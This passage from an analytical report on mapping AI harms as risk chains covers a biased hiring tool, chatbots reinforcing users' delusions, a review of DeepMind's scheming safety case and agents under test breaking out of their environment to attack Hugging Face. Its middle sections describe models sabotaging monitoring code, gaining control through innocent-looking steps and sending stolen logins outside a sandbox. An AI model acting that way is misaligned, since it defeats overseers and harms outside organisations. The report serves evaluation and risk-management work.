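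Their method has five steps. The company first sorts possible causes of harm, or "risk factors", into three layers: the AI system, the service provider and the user. It then writes risk scenarios and ranks them by impact and likelihood. For each important scenario, it picks out the relevant factors, draws a line through them in the order they would appear, and chooses controls along the line.

The case study is about an invented global firm, Company A, that uses AI to screen job applications. The model learns from past applications and the personnel department's decisions on them. It marks each new application as a pass or fail and highlights the words that most influenced the result. A member of the personnel department makes the decision, and the department head approves it. In the first of seven scenarios, the tool makes wrong predictions about people of a particular country, region, race,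 gender or age.

Matsumoto and Ema ask why nobody would prevent this, detect it or respond to it. Their answers give a line through 11 factors.

| Layer | Factors, in order | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Data balance, generalisation, interpretability, traceability | Balance the numbers of men and women in the training data; keep a comparison of results by group |
| Service provider | Fairness, transparency, consensus | Tell recruiters which groups the tool tends to mark down |
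| User | Human autonomy, expectation, controllability, proper use | Decide who has the final say; check decisions for discrimination |

The company doesn't need a control for every factor. Matsumoto and Ema advise choosing the controls that reduce the risk most and are affordable and easy to manage.

These factors aren't links in the sense used for the fraud, because "transparency" isn't something that either happens or doesn't. But an analyst can turn the line into links for one qualified woman who applies:

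1. The past decisions used for training favoured men.
2. Given those decisions, the tool marks her down.
3. Given the low mark, nobody warns the recruiter that the tool tends to mark women down.
4. Given no warning, the recruiter follows the tool.
5. Given the recruiter's decision, the head of the department approves the rejection.

Writing out the links exposes a problem with how Company A measures success. Its target is for at least 70% of the applicants who pass the screening to receive job offers. It doesn't measure how many suitable applicants the tool rejects, because it lacks the data. Suppose the tool passes 100 men and no women, and 70 of the men receive offers. The tool would meet the target, so meeting it gives no evidence about link 2. Unless Company A also makes fair treatment a requirement, this discrimination belongs to Srivastava's third pathway, in which nothing has failed.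 The control that compares results by group would reveal it.

Company A also adds new decisions to the training data and updates the model daily. If recruiters follow the tool, the next day's model will learn from decisions the tool influenced, so the chain loops from link 5 back to link 1. Matsumoto and Ema say that a risk chain can run in more than one direction, but the line in their case study runs straight from the data to the user. An analyst who copied it would miss how one unfair pattern could spread to later applicants.

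A chain suits this harm well even with the loop, because each rejection is a definite event that identifiable people could have prevented. But the company is invented, so the case study can't show whether the method reduces discrimination in practice.

### Long conversations with chatbots

Mental health harms from chatbots are harder to divide into links because they can develop over hundreds of messages. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, while most safety tests score a single reply or the end of a short scripted conversation. Users may also sleep less, withdraw from other people or use the chatbot compulsively, even if it never writes anything obviously unsafe.

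An analyst could sketch one such harm as a chain with a loop. In this scenario, a man wrongly worries that his neighbours are spying on him.

| Link | Worded as a condition | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He tells a chatbot about his belief | None in these studies | How many users do this |
| 2 | Given what he says, the chatbot supports the belief | Tests with scripted or simulated users | Replies in long conversations with real users |
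| 3 | Given that support, he becomes more certain | None in these studies | His certainty before and after |
| 4 | Given his certainty, he keeps talking (loop to link 2) | None in these studies | His urge to continue, and hours of use |
| 5 | Given continued use, nobody interrupts the pattern | Tests of whether the chatbot suggests help | Whether he accepts help, or anyone else notices |
| 6 | Given no interruption, he comes to harm | Individual cases | Health records linked to conversations |

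Most of the evidence concerns link 2. Psychosis-bench, a test that Morrin and colleagues describe, uses 12-turn scenarios and scores each reply on whether it grounds the user, perpetuates a delusion or amplifies it. It also counts how often the chatbot offers a safety intervention, which gives some evidence on link 5. SIM-VAIL combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed, and runs each of the 30 combinations for up to ten turns. Both tests can show when a conversation starts to go wrong.

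*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, tested ten models on 809 measures of helpful or harmful behaviour. One AI model played a teenage or adult user for up to six turns, raising planned challenges, and another judged the conversation. Across 48,540 conversations, the tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%, and in 44.6% for psychological harms.

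These percentages don't mean that chatbots harm about half their users. The harmful behaviours range from encouraging dependence to doing a student's work without teaching anything. Experts also reviewed a sample of the conversations and judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of them. But pressure may not explain much of the result. In a small check, removing the simulator's adversarial guidance lowered the rate of detected failures only from 39.8% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance.

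ImpactBench gives no evidence for links 3 and 4, because a simulated user has no beliefs to strengthen and keeps talking because it is instructed to. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had human experts review some of the automated judgements, and the experts' majority view matched the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. This agreement supports using the scores to measure what the models wrote, but not how a person would react.

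Even for link 2, six turns may be too few. Suppose a chatbot supports the man's belief in 2% of its replies. If the replies are independent, the chance of seeing at least one such reply is 11% in a six-turn test and more than 99% in a 300-turn conversation. The replies probably aren't independent, because the chatbot's earlier agreement with him becomes part of the input for its next reply. Morrin and colleagues mention a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The longest test they describe, OpenAI's evaluation of replies about suicide and self-harm, has 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the test conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable.

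ImpactBench also runs only six conversations for each model on each measure, which is too few to rule out rare failures. By a standard calculation that Srivastava uses, six passes out of six would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence. To establish that the rate is below one in 1,000, evaluators would need 2,995 conversations without a failure, all representative of real use. Even a rare failure could affect many people if millions use the chatbot.

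The chain can also mislead an analyst about safeguards. In the fraud case, stopping any link prevents the harm. But if a chatbot abruptly refuses to continue when the man becomes distressed, it breaks the loop and may leave him alone during a crisis. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that unplanned disconnections can interrupt help from a crisis line. They don't claim that this proves refusals harmful, but an evaluator who counts every refusal as a success has assumed that refusing is safe without testing it.

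Researchers could fill some of the empty cells by asking people, after each conversation, how certain they feel about their belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they want to continue. They could also record how well participants sleep that night. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to collect reports of suspected cases, and patients to donate their conversations for comparison with their health records. These data would be better evidence than analyzing more text, because two people can write similar messages in very different mental states, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

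### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Risk chain analysis can be at least roughly applied to loss of control, although an AI system could find a route to harm that nobody has listed. Google DeepMind based a public *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, on something like a two-link chain. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic *situational awareness*, an understanding of its own circumstances. Google DeepMind tested both abilities and concluded that the model wasn't capable enough to cause severe harm this way.

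This argument works only if every route to the harm requires the missing ability. It fails if even one route needs neither stealth nor situational awareness.

Barrett and colleagues (2026) looked for such routes in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers spent about four person-months in total and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They drew their own pathways to test whether severe harm requires the two abilities and to find which safety systems would have to fail. They also needed to know how bad the harm could be before deciding how rigorous the argument had to be. They recommend that reviewers draw their own pathways before reading a developer's analysis, so that it doesn't limit the possibilities they consider.

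They found two classes of pathway. On a *precursor pathway*, the company's safeguards weaken in a way that a later model could exploit. On a *harm-materialisation pathway*, a model causes severe harm directly. Either can happen whether or not a model has harmful aims.

| Class | Model with harmful aims | Model without harmful aims |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor | It adds small flaws to code for monitoring or safety tests | Staff hand more work to AI and gradually stop understanding it |
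| Harm-materialisation | It combines innocent-looking actions to gain control of important systems | An employee gives an agent too much access, and a mistake causes severe damage |

The safety case considers sabotage of code, research and decisions. All three involve a model working against the company, so the safety case leaves out harms that nobody intends. This is partly because most of Google DeepMind's paper is about scheming, which doesn't include accidents. But its headline claim is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. That claim also covers accidental harm, which the argument doesn't address.

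The reviewers' objection to the left-hand column is more damaging because it concerns scheming itself. A model in use has instructions, a memory and tools, from which it may learn about its circumstances. It may also need little stealth if each of its actions looks normal and only the combination is harmful. Barrett and colleagues divided the system into 11 components, including the monitors and the people who review the model's work, and found that Google DeepMind's evaluations tested only one, the model itself. Those evaluations would appear on an evidence map as proxies for what the whole system can do.

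Barrett and colleagues also challenge Google DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Google DeepMind infers from this premise that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues cite the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and the software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. Knight Capital is a weak example because its loss was well below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure does contradict the premise, since its estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone. But it was an accident, so it doesn't show how easily a model could cause such a failure on purpose.

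The reviewers consider gradual over-reliance on AI highly plausible unless oversight is strong. They rate the plausibility of deliberate weakening of safeguards as low to moderate, but rising. They made these judgements without detailed knowledge of how Google uses its models internally. The judgements are enough to show that the safety case left out credible routes to harm, but not how likely each route is.

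Precursor pathways also show a limit of the chain format. Weakened safeguards change the probabilities of other links, but they aren't a necessary link themselves, because a model might cause severe harm even with the safeguards intact. If code reviewers come to trust the AI and catch 80% of dangerous changes instead of 95%, the share that gets through rises from 5% to 20%, and the risk from that route quadruples. An analyst who looked only for new links would miss this increase, so evidence for a link that depends on human review needs a date, just as evidence about a model does.

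### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test shows how a chain can start without a human attacker. An analyst could describe an incident of this kind in five links:

1. Evaluators give AI agents a task that calls for hacking skills.
2. Given the task, the test environment leaves them a way to reach outside systems.
3. Given that route, the agents try to break into an outside organisation.
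4. Given the attempt, nobody monitoring the test stops them.
5. Given no intervention, the organisation's own defences fail.

The analyst has to ask who set the task and what the agents could reach, rather than who the attacker is. Link 1 is certain in any test of hacking ability. Engineers can check link 2 by inspecting the test environment and trying to get out of it, regardless of which model will be tested.

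Scores from cyber ranges are relevant mainly to link 5. Link 3 depends on what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. The closest published figure comes from AISI's own July incident, in which 10 of 122 runs went out of scope. That figure is only a rough guide to tests with other tasks and less internet access.

Barrett and colleagues had described a similar route in April 2026. In their invented scenario, a safety researcher tests an agent in an environment with a powerful account and unrestricted internet access. The agent finds passwords and other valuable material, sends some login details out and establishes itself on an outside system. They judged that the agent would need hacking skill and the ability to plan, and that stealth and situational awareness would help but weren't necessary.

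In their scenario, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, the agent begins by taking its own developer's assets. But both have the same weak point, the boundary of the test environment. Analysts can therefore anticipate part of an unintended attack without predicting the target or the method. A safeguard at link 2 is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agents would do outside the test environment.

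### Do these harms have a sequence at all?

An agent's break-in still happens one step at a time. But in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) describe harms that come from how parts of a system affect one another. They compare such systems to a blended soup. If it tastes wrong, the cook can't take out one ingredient and may find that only the combination was bad.

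The paper's example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. The system retrieves his recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside service uses them to classify him as having a mental health crisis. Another AI model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company files a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress.

An analyst could write this harm as a sequence of links, but the difficulty is that every part may have worked as its owner intended. The database found the right messages, and the outside service may be accurate on the cases its owner tested. Suppose the service wrongly reports a crisis for 2% of employees who write one stressed message, but for 20% when it also receives a week of late-night emails. A test with single messages would then understate the error rate tenfold. If the analyst writes the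 link as "given the retrieved messages, the service reports a crisis", they can see that the test left out the retrieved messages. An end-to-end test would also find the error, but the evaluators would need records from each part to explain it.

Those records may be hard to get. Neumann and Singh point out that the employer, the outside service and the model's developer each see and control only their own part. Perhaps nobody knows every step, so an analyst who draws the chain from one company's documents could leave out a step that belongs to another.

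The objection is stronger when the sequence changes from one use to the next. An AI agent may choose its tools while it works, so a chain drawn from yesterday's run may not describe today's. Instead of trying to list every possible sequence, Srivastava suggests limiting which tools the agent can use, which actions it can take without a person's approval and how much work it can delegate. Evaluators would then check the full record of each run for violations, even when the final answer was correct. If they found none in 60 runs, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would still be 6%. This method is also untested, and it can only find violations of limits that somebody thought to set.

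Neumann and Singh present their approach as a supplement to tests of individual models. They offer examples and research directions but don't measure how often such cascades cause harm. Their argument is a good reason to word links carefully and test them together, but it doesn't show that most unintended harms don't follow a sequence of steps.

### Capability and the choice of method

Incident reports give another reason to look beyond the model. CSET studied reports in the AI Incident Database and identified six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. It warns that measures aimed only at models could miss some of these, particularly failures of human oversight and "integration harms". It also found that, so far, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many incidents involved single-purpose systems, which policies based on a model's general abilities or computing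 power would miss.

The hiring tool shows how this can happen, because none of its five links requires a powerful model, and a better model might reproduce the bias in past decisions more accurately. In the break-in by agents, however, link 5 requires considerable skill. Capability could therefore have a strong effect on some harms even if the correlation across all incidents is weak. The database can also include only harms that have happened and that somebody has reported. This makes it a poor guide to rare disasters, and probably to slow harms such as a user's withdrawal from friends, which people may not connect to a chatbot.

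A chain is most useful for an unintended harm when the analyst can name the harmful event and the steps it depends on. A wrongful rejection and a break-in by agents both qualify. For the man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him, the chain shows what researchers haven't measured, but dividing his decline into events makes it look more abrupt than it is. Studies that follow his certainty and behaviour over time would suit his case better.

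A risk chain is least suitable when small effects accumulate and no event marks the harm. In ImpactBench, models avoided harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of the tests about learning and skill development, the lowest result of any area. Suppose a chatbot does so much homework for 1,000 students that each learns slightly less. To draw a chain, an analyst would have to choose an event, such as failing an exam. If only ten students fail because of the chatbot, the chain would leave out the loss to the other 990. A study that compared how much students learn with and without the chatbot would include all 1,000.

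## How do gaps in the map become tasks for particular methods and organisations?

To turn a coverage gap into a task, an analyst has to work out why the evidence is missing, whether it is worth getting, how to get it and who could get it. The analyst starts with why it is missing, because building a test that doesn't exist is different work from obtaining a result that somebody is keeping private.

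### Four kinds of gap

Some links have no test. None of the biological studies, for example, tested whether AI would help anyone release a pathogen. Other links have only a proxy, such as the listening tests for link 4 of the fraud. Evidence can also be out of date, for example if researchers tested a voice-cloning tool that fraudsters have since replaced with a better one. Finally, the bank, developer or government that collected the evidence may not have shared it.

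If no test exists, somebody has to design one. If there is only a proxy, researchers can check whether its results predict anything closer to the real event. If the evidence is outdated, it may be enough to repeat the old test on a new model. If the evidence exists but hasn't been shared, somebody has to get permission to use it. A researcher who designs an experiment instead may spend a year estimating a figure that a bank already has. A link can have several of these problems at once. For example, the evidence on link 2 of the fraud consists of proxies and will become more outdated with each new model.

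The fraud evidence map also marks links 3, 5 and 6 as "not searched". The first task for these links is to read the literature and ask telephone companies, banks and police what they already record.

### Which gap to work on first

A gap deserves attention if the link could greatly change the total risk, its probability is very uncertain, and testing it would be feasible, lawful and safe. The table applies these criteria to the fraud, using the earlier figures for a fraudster with AI. Both the figures and the ranges are invented.

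| Link | Best guess | Plausible range | Highest ÷ lowest | Difficulty of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and details | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.95 | 1.2 | Low, with consenting volunteers |
| 2. Message or voice | 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.95 | 1.4 | Low, with volunteers and raters |
| 3. Contact reaches her | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2 | Low, if telephone companies share their counts |
| 4. She believes it | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.4 | 8 | High, because realistic calls deceive people and may distress them |
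| 5. She sends the money | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 2.3 | Medium, because victims are hard to find |
| 6. Bank neither stops nor recovers it | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 9 | Low, if banks share their records |

The total is a product, so dividing the top of a link's range by the bottom gives the factor by which that link alone could change the total. Link 4 is the bottleneck, but if researchers already knew that its probability was 0.2, testing it again would add nothing. Link 6 should come first because, although it is not a bottleneck, it is the most uncertain link in the table and one of the cheapest to check.

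The ranking can change once the analyst knows what decision the evidence is for. In the earlier example, an overnight hold costs £100,000 a year and halves link 6, and the bank's customers face 10,000 attempts a year. If link 6 is 0.1, the hold would save about £73,000 a year and isn't worth buying. At 0.9, it would save about £656,000. The break-even point is about 0.14, so even a rough count from the bank's records could show whether the hold is worth buying.

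Link 4 is almost as uncertain, but with the other links at their best guesses, the hold would save about £128,000 even if only 5% of customers believed the call, so testing link 4 would not change this decision. It might change another, such as whether to pay for a campaign teaching families to agree on a password.

An analyst should rule out tests that nobody can run lawfully or safely, however high they rank. Cyber tests can be dangerous as well as biological ones, since AISI's agents acted against real people during a routine cyber evaluation. Timing also matters, because a test that takes a year to build may be ready only after the model it was meant for has been replaced. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), policymakers and AI companies often overestimate how many good safety tests exist and underestimate how long new ones take to build.

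### When a safeguard is better than another test

The bank could skip the research on link 4 and introduce the hold, because the hold would be worth its cost at any plausible value for that link. A safeguard is usually better than more research when every likely test result would lead to the same decision. It is also better when the test itself would be dangerous, as with releasing a pathogen.

But safeguards also burden people who were never at risk. If the bank's customers make 500,000 genuine first payments a year and the hold prevents 170 losses, it delays about 2,900 genuine payments for each one. A safeguard may also fail in ways that only testing would reveal. For example, the deceived customer may confirm to the clerk that she is paying for a boiler.

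The bank could test the safeguard as it introduces it. If it can only call some customers back at first, it could choose them at random and compare their losses with everyone else's. With 10,000 attempts a year and the best guesses above, it would expect about 170 victims in the half of its customers without the hold and 85 in the other half, which is a clear difference. With 1,000 attempts and the figures for fraud without AI, it would expect about five victims without the hold and two with it, and chance could easily hide the effect.

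### How Weidinger and colleagues divided the work

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known proposal for sharing out evaluations. It sorts them into three layers by how much context they include. *Capability* evaluations examine an AI system and its parts, such as its outputs or training data. *Human interaction* evaluations examine what happens to people who use the system or encounter its outputs. *Systemic impact* evaluations look for effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

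For misinformation, evaluators might use a capability test to count a model's false statements, a human interaction test to measure whether readers believe them, and a systemic study to find out whether people come to trust the news less. They can work on all three at once. In the fraud chain, link 2 depends mostly on the model's capability, links 4 and 5 depend on the customer, and link 6 depends on an institution.

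Weidinger and colleagues also collected the safety evaluations they could find up to 10 October 2023. Most were in the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three-quarters of the evaluations covered text. Only four covered audio and none covered video, so an analyst interested in cloned voices would have found very little. The group warned that a risk might be poorly covered even if it had many evaluations. They found 83 evaluations of how AI systems represent groups of people, but 60 covered only text and several tested little beyond stereotypes about gender and jobs.

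*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to 15 December 2023 and reviewed more than 200 evaluations, with much the same result. CREST's article *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, which draws on this work, puts the shares at 85.6% for capability, 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact.

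These counts are out of date. They predate almost all the biological and cyber evaluations on the earlier maps, including the large trials with people. Reuel and colleagues made a newer and larger count in 2025, but it can't be used to update the shares because they deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society. Trials with people have clearly become more common since 2023, but it is harder to know whether their share of all evaluations has grown.

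Weidinger and colleagues give a model's developer the main responsibility for capability evaluations, because the developer knows the model best and controls it. Companies that build products on the model are best placed to study human interaction, since they can see how customers use the product. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge, public data and a duty to protect the public over the long term. All of them share some responsibility for every layer, and a company that both develops a model and sells products built on it is responsible for the capability and human interaction layers.

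All the authors worked at Google DeepMind, and their division of the work gives model developers the layer that was already best covered. The reasoning is still sound for many products. It works less well for the fraud, because the company that sells the voice-cloning tool can observe the man who types in the script but not the woman who answers the telephone. The bank has the best evidence on link 6, but it neither built nor sold the AI system.

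### Assigning the six links

For each link, the analyst needs somebody with access to the evidence, the skill to interpret it and the authority to collect it, but often no single organisation has all three. A bank has the payment records but may not be allowed to share them. Academics may know how to run a trial with people, but they can't compel a telephone company to count its calls. Skill in running such trials also varies between fields. According to *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, studies involving human data make up only about 9% of papers at leading computer science venues, so a psychology department may be a better choice for link 4 than an AI laboratory.

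| Link | Kind of gap | Suitable method | Who could do it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Target and details | Proxy | Search for consenting volunteers' details with a current AI agent | Academics, with social media platforms reporting bulk collection of profiles | An independent evaluator |
| 2. Message or voice | Proxy that dates quickly | Trial of volunteers with and without the tool; attempts to clone a voice without consent | The model's developer and the company that sells the voice tool | A government institute or independent evaluator |
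| 3. Contact reaches her | Not searched; evidence probably unshared | Counts of scam calls blocked, delivered and answered | Telephone companies | The telecoms regulator |
| 4. She believes it | Proxy | Simulated calls to consenting volunteers | Academics, with approval from an ethics committee | A second research team |
| 5. She sends the money | Not searched | Interviews with people who believed such a call, whether or not they paid | Academics, with police and victims' charities helping to find people | Police, against reported cases |
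| 6. Bank neither stops nor recovers it | Not searched; evidence probably unshared | Counts of payments stopped, released and recovered | Banks | The financial regulator |

The hardest task in the table is the simulated call. Researchers could recruit families who agree that one member may receive a call in a relative's cloned voice at some point in the next six months. The relative would also have to consent. The caller would ask for help, and a researcher would end the call and explain before anyone moved money. Volunteers who expect a test call will be more suspicious than the customer in the scenario, so the study would probably underestimate how often people believe such calls. It would still be much closer to link 4 than asking people to compare two recordings.

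Other chains need different specialists. A biological chain may need a laboratory licensed to handle the material, and a government institute may have to run any test that uses classified information.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of assignment to risk management as a whole. For each of five stages, from planning to mitigation, it lists the unresolved problems and identifies who is best placed to address them. The candidates include developers, deployers (organisations that put an AI system to use), regulators, standards bodies, researchers and outside evaluators. One problem is that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

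They also classify each problem by its cause. Experts may not agree on the science, new AI practices may conflict with established risk management, or organisations may fail to do what everyone agrees they should. The cause affects who should get the task. If researchers disagree about how to measure belief in a cloned voice, a regulator that orders companies to measure it will get numbers nobody can interpret. If everyone agrees that banks should count the payments they stop and some banks don't, the task belongs to the regulator, because more research won't help.

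Ziosi and colleagues leave the solutions to the organisations concerned. They also warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe.

### What the EU Code requires of developers

Developers of the most advanced models have the most detailed instructions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to meet binding duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires them to identify severe, large-scale risks from a model and develop "appropriate" scenarios for each one, but lets them decide how many scenarios to develop and in how much detail.

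Developers must then model each risk with methods that are at least state of the art. The glossary describes this as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, which is close to drawing a risk chain. Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough. Evaluators have to elicit at least as much capability from the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so a scenario with a skilled gang requires more thorough testing than one with a lone amateur.

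The chapter does not explicitly require developers to match each evaluation to a step in a pathway. A developer could map a pathway carefully and run twenty evaluations without telling readers that nineteen of them concern the same step.

The chapter also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, in addition to the developer's own staff, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The second is for a developer that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. That developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

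Evaluators need enough time, and the chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That may be enough for an automated test, but Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices lasted eight weeks, twice as long, not counting the time needed to design it and recruit participants. Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so developers have a reason to prefer quick tests even where only a slow one would fill the gap.

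The fraud may fall outside these rules. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Its definition of manipulation concerns large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it does not cover one retired bank customer. Signatories must also look for other severe risks, including risks to economic security, so a developer might include fraud on a very large scale. Even then, the duties apply to the developer, not to the customer's bank.

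### Links that nobody owns

In a company that signs the Code, senior managers must be responsible for managing each risk, and someone who isn't responsible for building or selling the product must monitor how they do it. No similar arrangement covers a whole chain. Link 4 of the fraud happens in a customer's home, where no organisation is responsible for what she believes. Neither bank may act to recover the money if hers has already sent it and the recipient's is waiting for a formal request.

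Each organisation may improve its own link without making the fraud rarer. Suppose the voice company blocks clones of celebrities, the telephone company blocks numbers that people have already reported, and the bank sends a text message warning about scams. All three can truthfully report progress, but a fraudster can still clone the voice of a customer's grandson, call from a new number and tell the customer to ignore the text.

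One response is for developers to keep control of their models while other organisations manage the risks. Developers know little about how banks handle payments or how frightened people make decisions, and the public has no particular reason to trust their judgement about which risks are acceptable. A regulator, a consumer body or a group of banks could draw the chain, decide where a safeguard would prevent the most harm and ask the developer to do only the part that requires access to the model. Companies already do something similar to combat images of child sexual abuse, where specialist organisations maintain shared lists of known images.

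Developers have the money and the technical staff, while regulators have little of either. This is a good reason to require developers to provide access, information and perhaps funding, but not a reason to let them choose the scenarios or judge the results. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) draws on transport, aerospace and pharmaceuticals to conclude that a field needs established evaluation institutions as well as good measurements. For the fraud, the simplest arrangement might be to make one regulator responsible for the chain and assign it any link that nobody else accepts.

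### Conflicts of interest

The organisation with the best access to a link often has a stake in the result. A developer wants to release its model, and a bank would rather not publish a figure that makes it look careless. The bank can choose a flattering definition without falsifying anything. Suppose its software flags 1,000 fraudulent payments, of which staff stop 950, and misses another 1,000, which go through. The bank could report that it stops 95% of the fraud it detects, even though it stops less than half of all fraudulent payments. To prevent this, the regulator could set the definition before any bank sees its own result.

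The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. That excludes a consultancy that depends financially on one developer's contracts, but the developer still choosing the evaluator remains a problem. For testing after release, signatories must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and may not retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish what they find.

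Weidinger and colleagues recommend that evaluators who provide public assurance withhold their tests from developers, because developers may optimise their models for tests they know. In the fraud example, a voice company that knew which 50 voices the evaluators would try to clone could pass by blocking just those 50.

Academics have conflicts of interest too. Reuel and colleagues disclosed that some of them had worked on models or evaluations that their survey scored, and they applied the same procedure to every source. This lets readers take the conflict into account.

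### Publishing and updating the map

A finished map shows where evidence is weak, and both regulators and criminals can read it. A fraudster gains very little from learning that no published study covers link 5, but would gain a lot from learning that one bank never holds payments below £3,500. The analyst can publish the chain, the kind of gap and the organisation responsible, and give amounts, names and methods only to people who need them to fix the problem.

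Too much secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes, and may lead two teams to pay for the same test. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their risk assessments, with sensitive details removed, where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls this a significant improvement on existing practice, but says full reports with only the dangerous information removed would be better. Under the Code's disclosure rules for testing after release, a developer can't delay an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days without exceptional reasons, such as a material increase in the risk.

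Someone also has to keep the maps current. Signatories must update their report on a model if new capabilities, new uses, an incident or better evaluation methods seriously weaken the case that its risks are acceptable. They must update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. After a serious incident, they must also report the chain of events that led to it within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These incident reports could show regulators how real chains unfold. They will mostly describe attempts that succeeded, although under the Code they should also include patterns in near misses.

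These duties cover only the developer's own model, so the organisation responsible for the fraud chain would have to update the rest. It wouldn't need to repeat everything for each new model. A better voice tool could affect links 2 and 4, but the bank's records for link 6 remain useful until the bank changes its procedures or fraudsters change how they move money. The organisation can record in each row the event that would make it out of date.

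For the links that do depend on the model, evaluators could run a cheap listening test on every new voice tool and repeat the simulated calls only if listeners accept noticeably more clones than before. This stops working once listeners accept nearly every clone, because a new tool can't score much higher even if it can now also hold a convincing conversation. The evaluators would then need a harder test or another round of calls.
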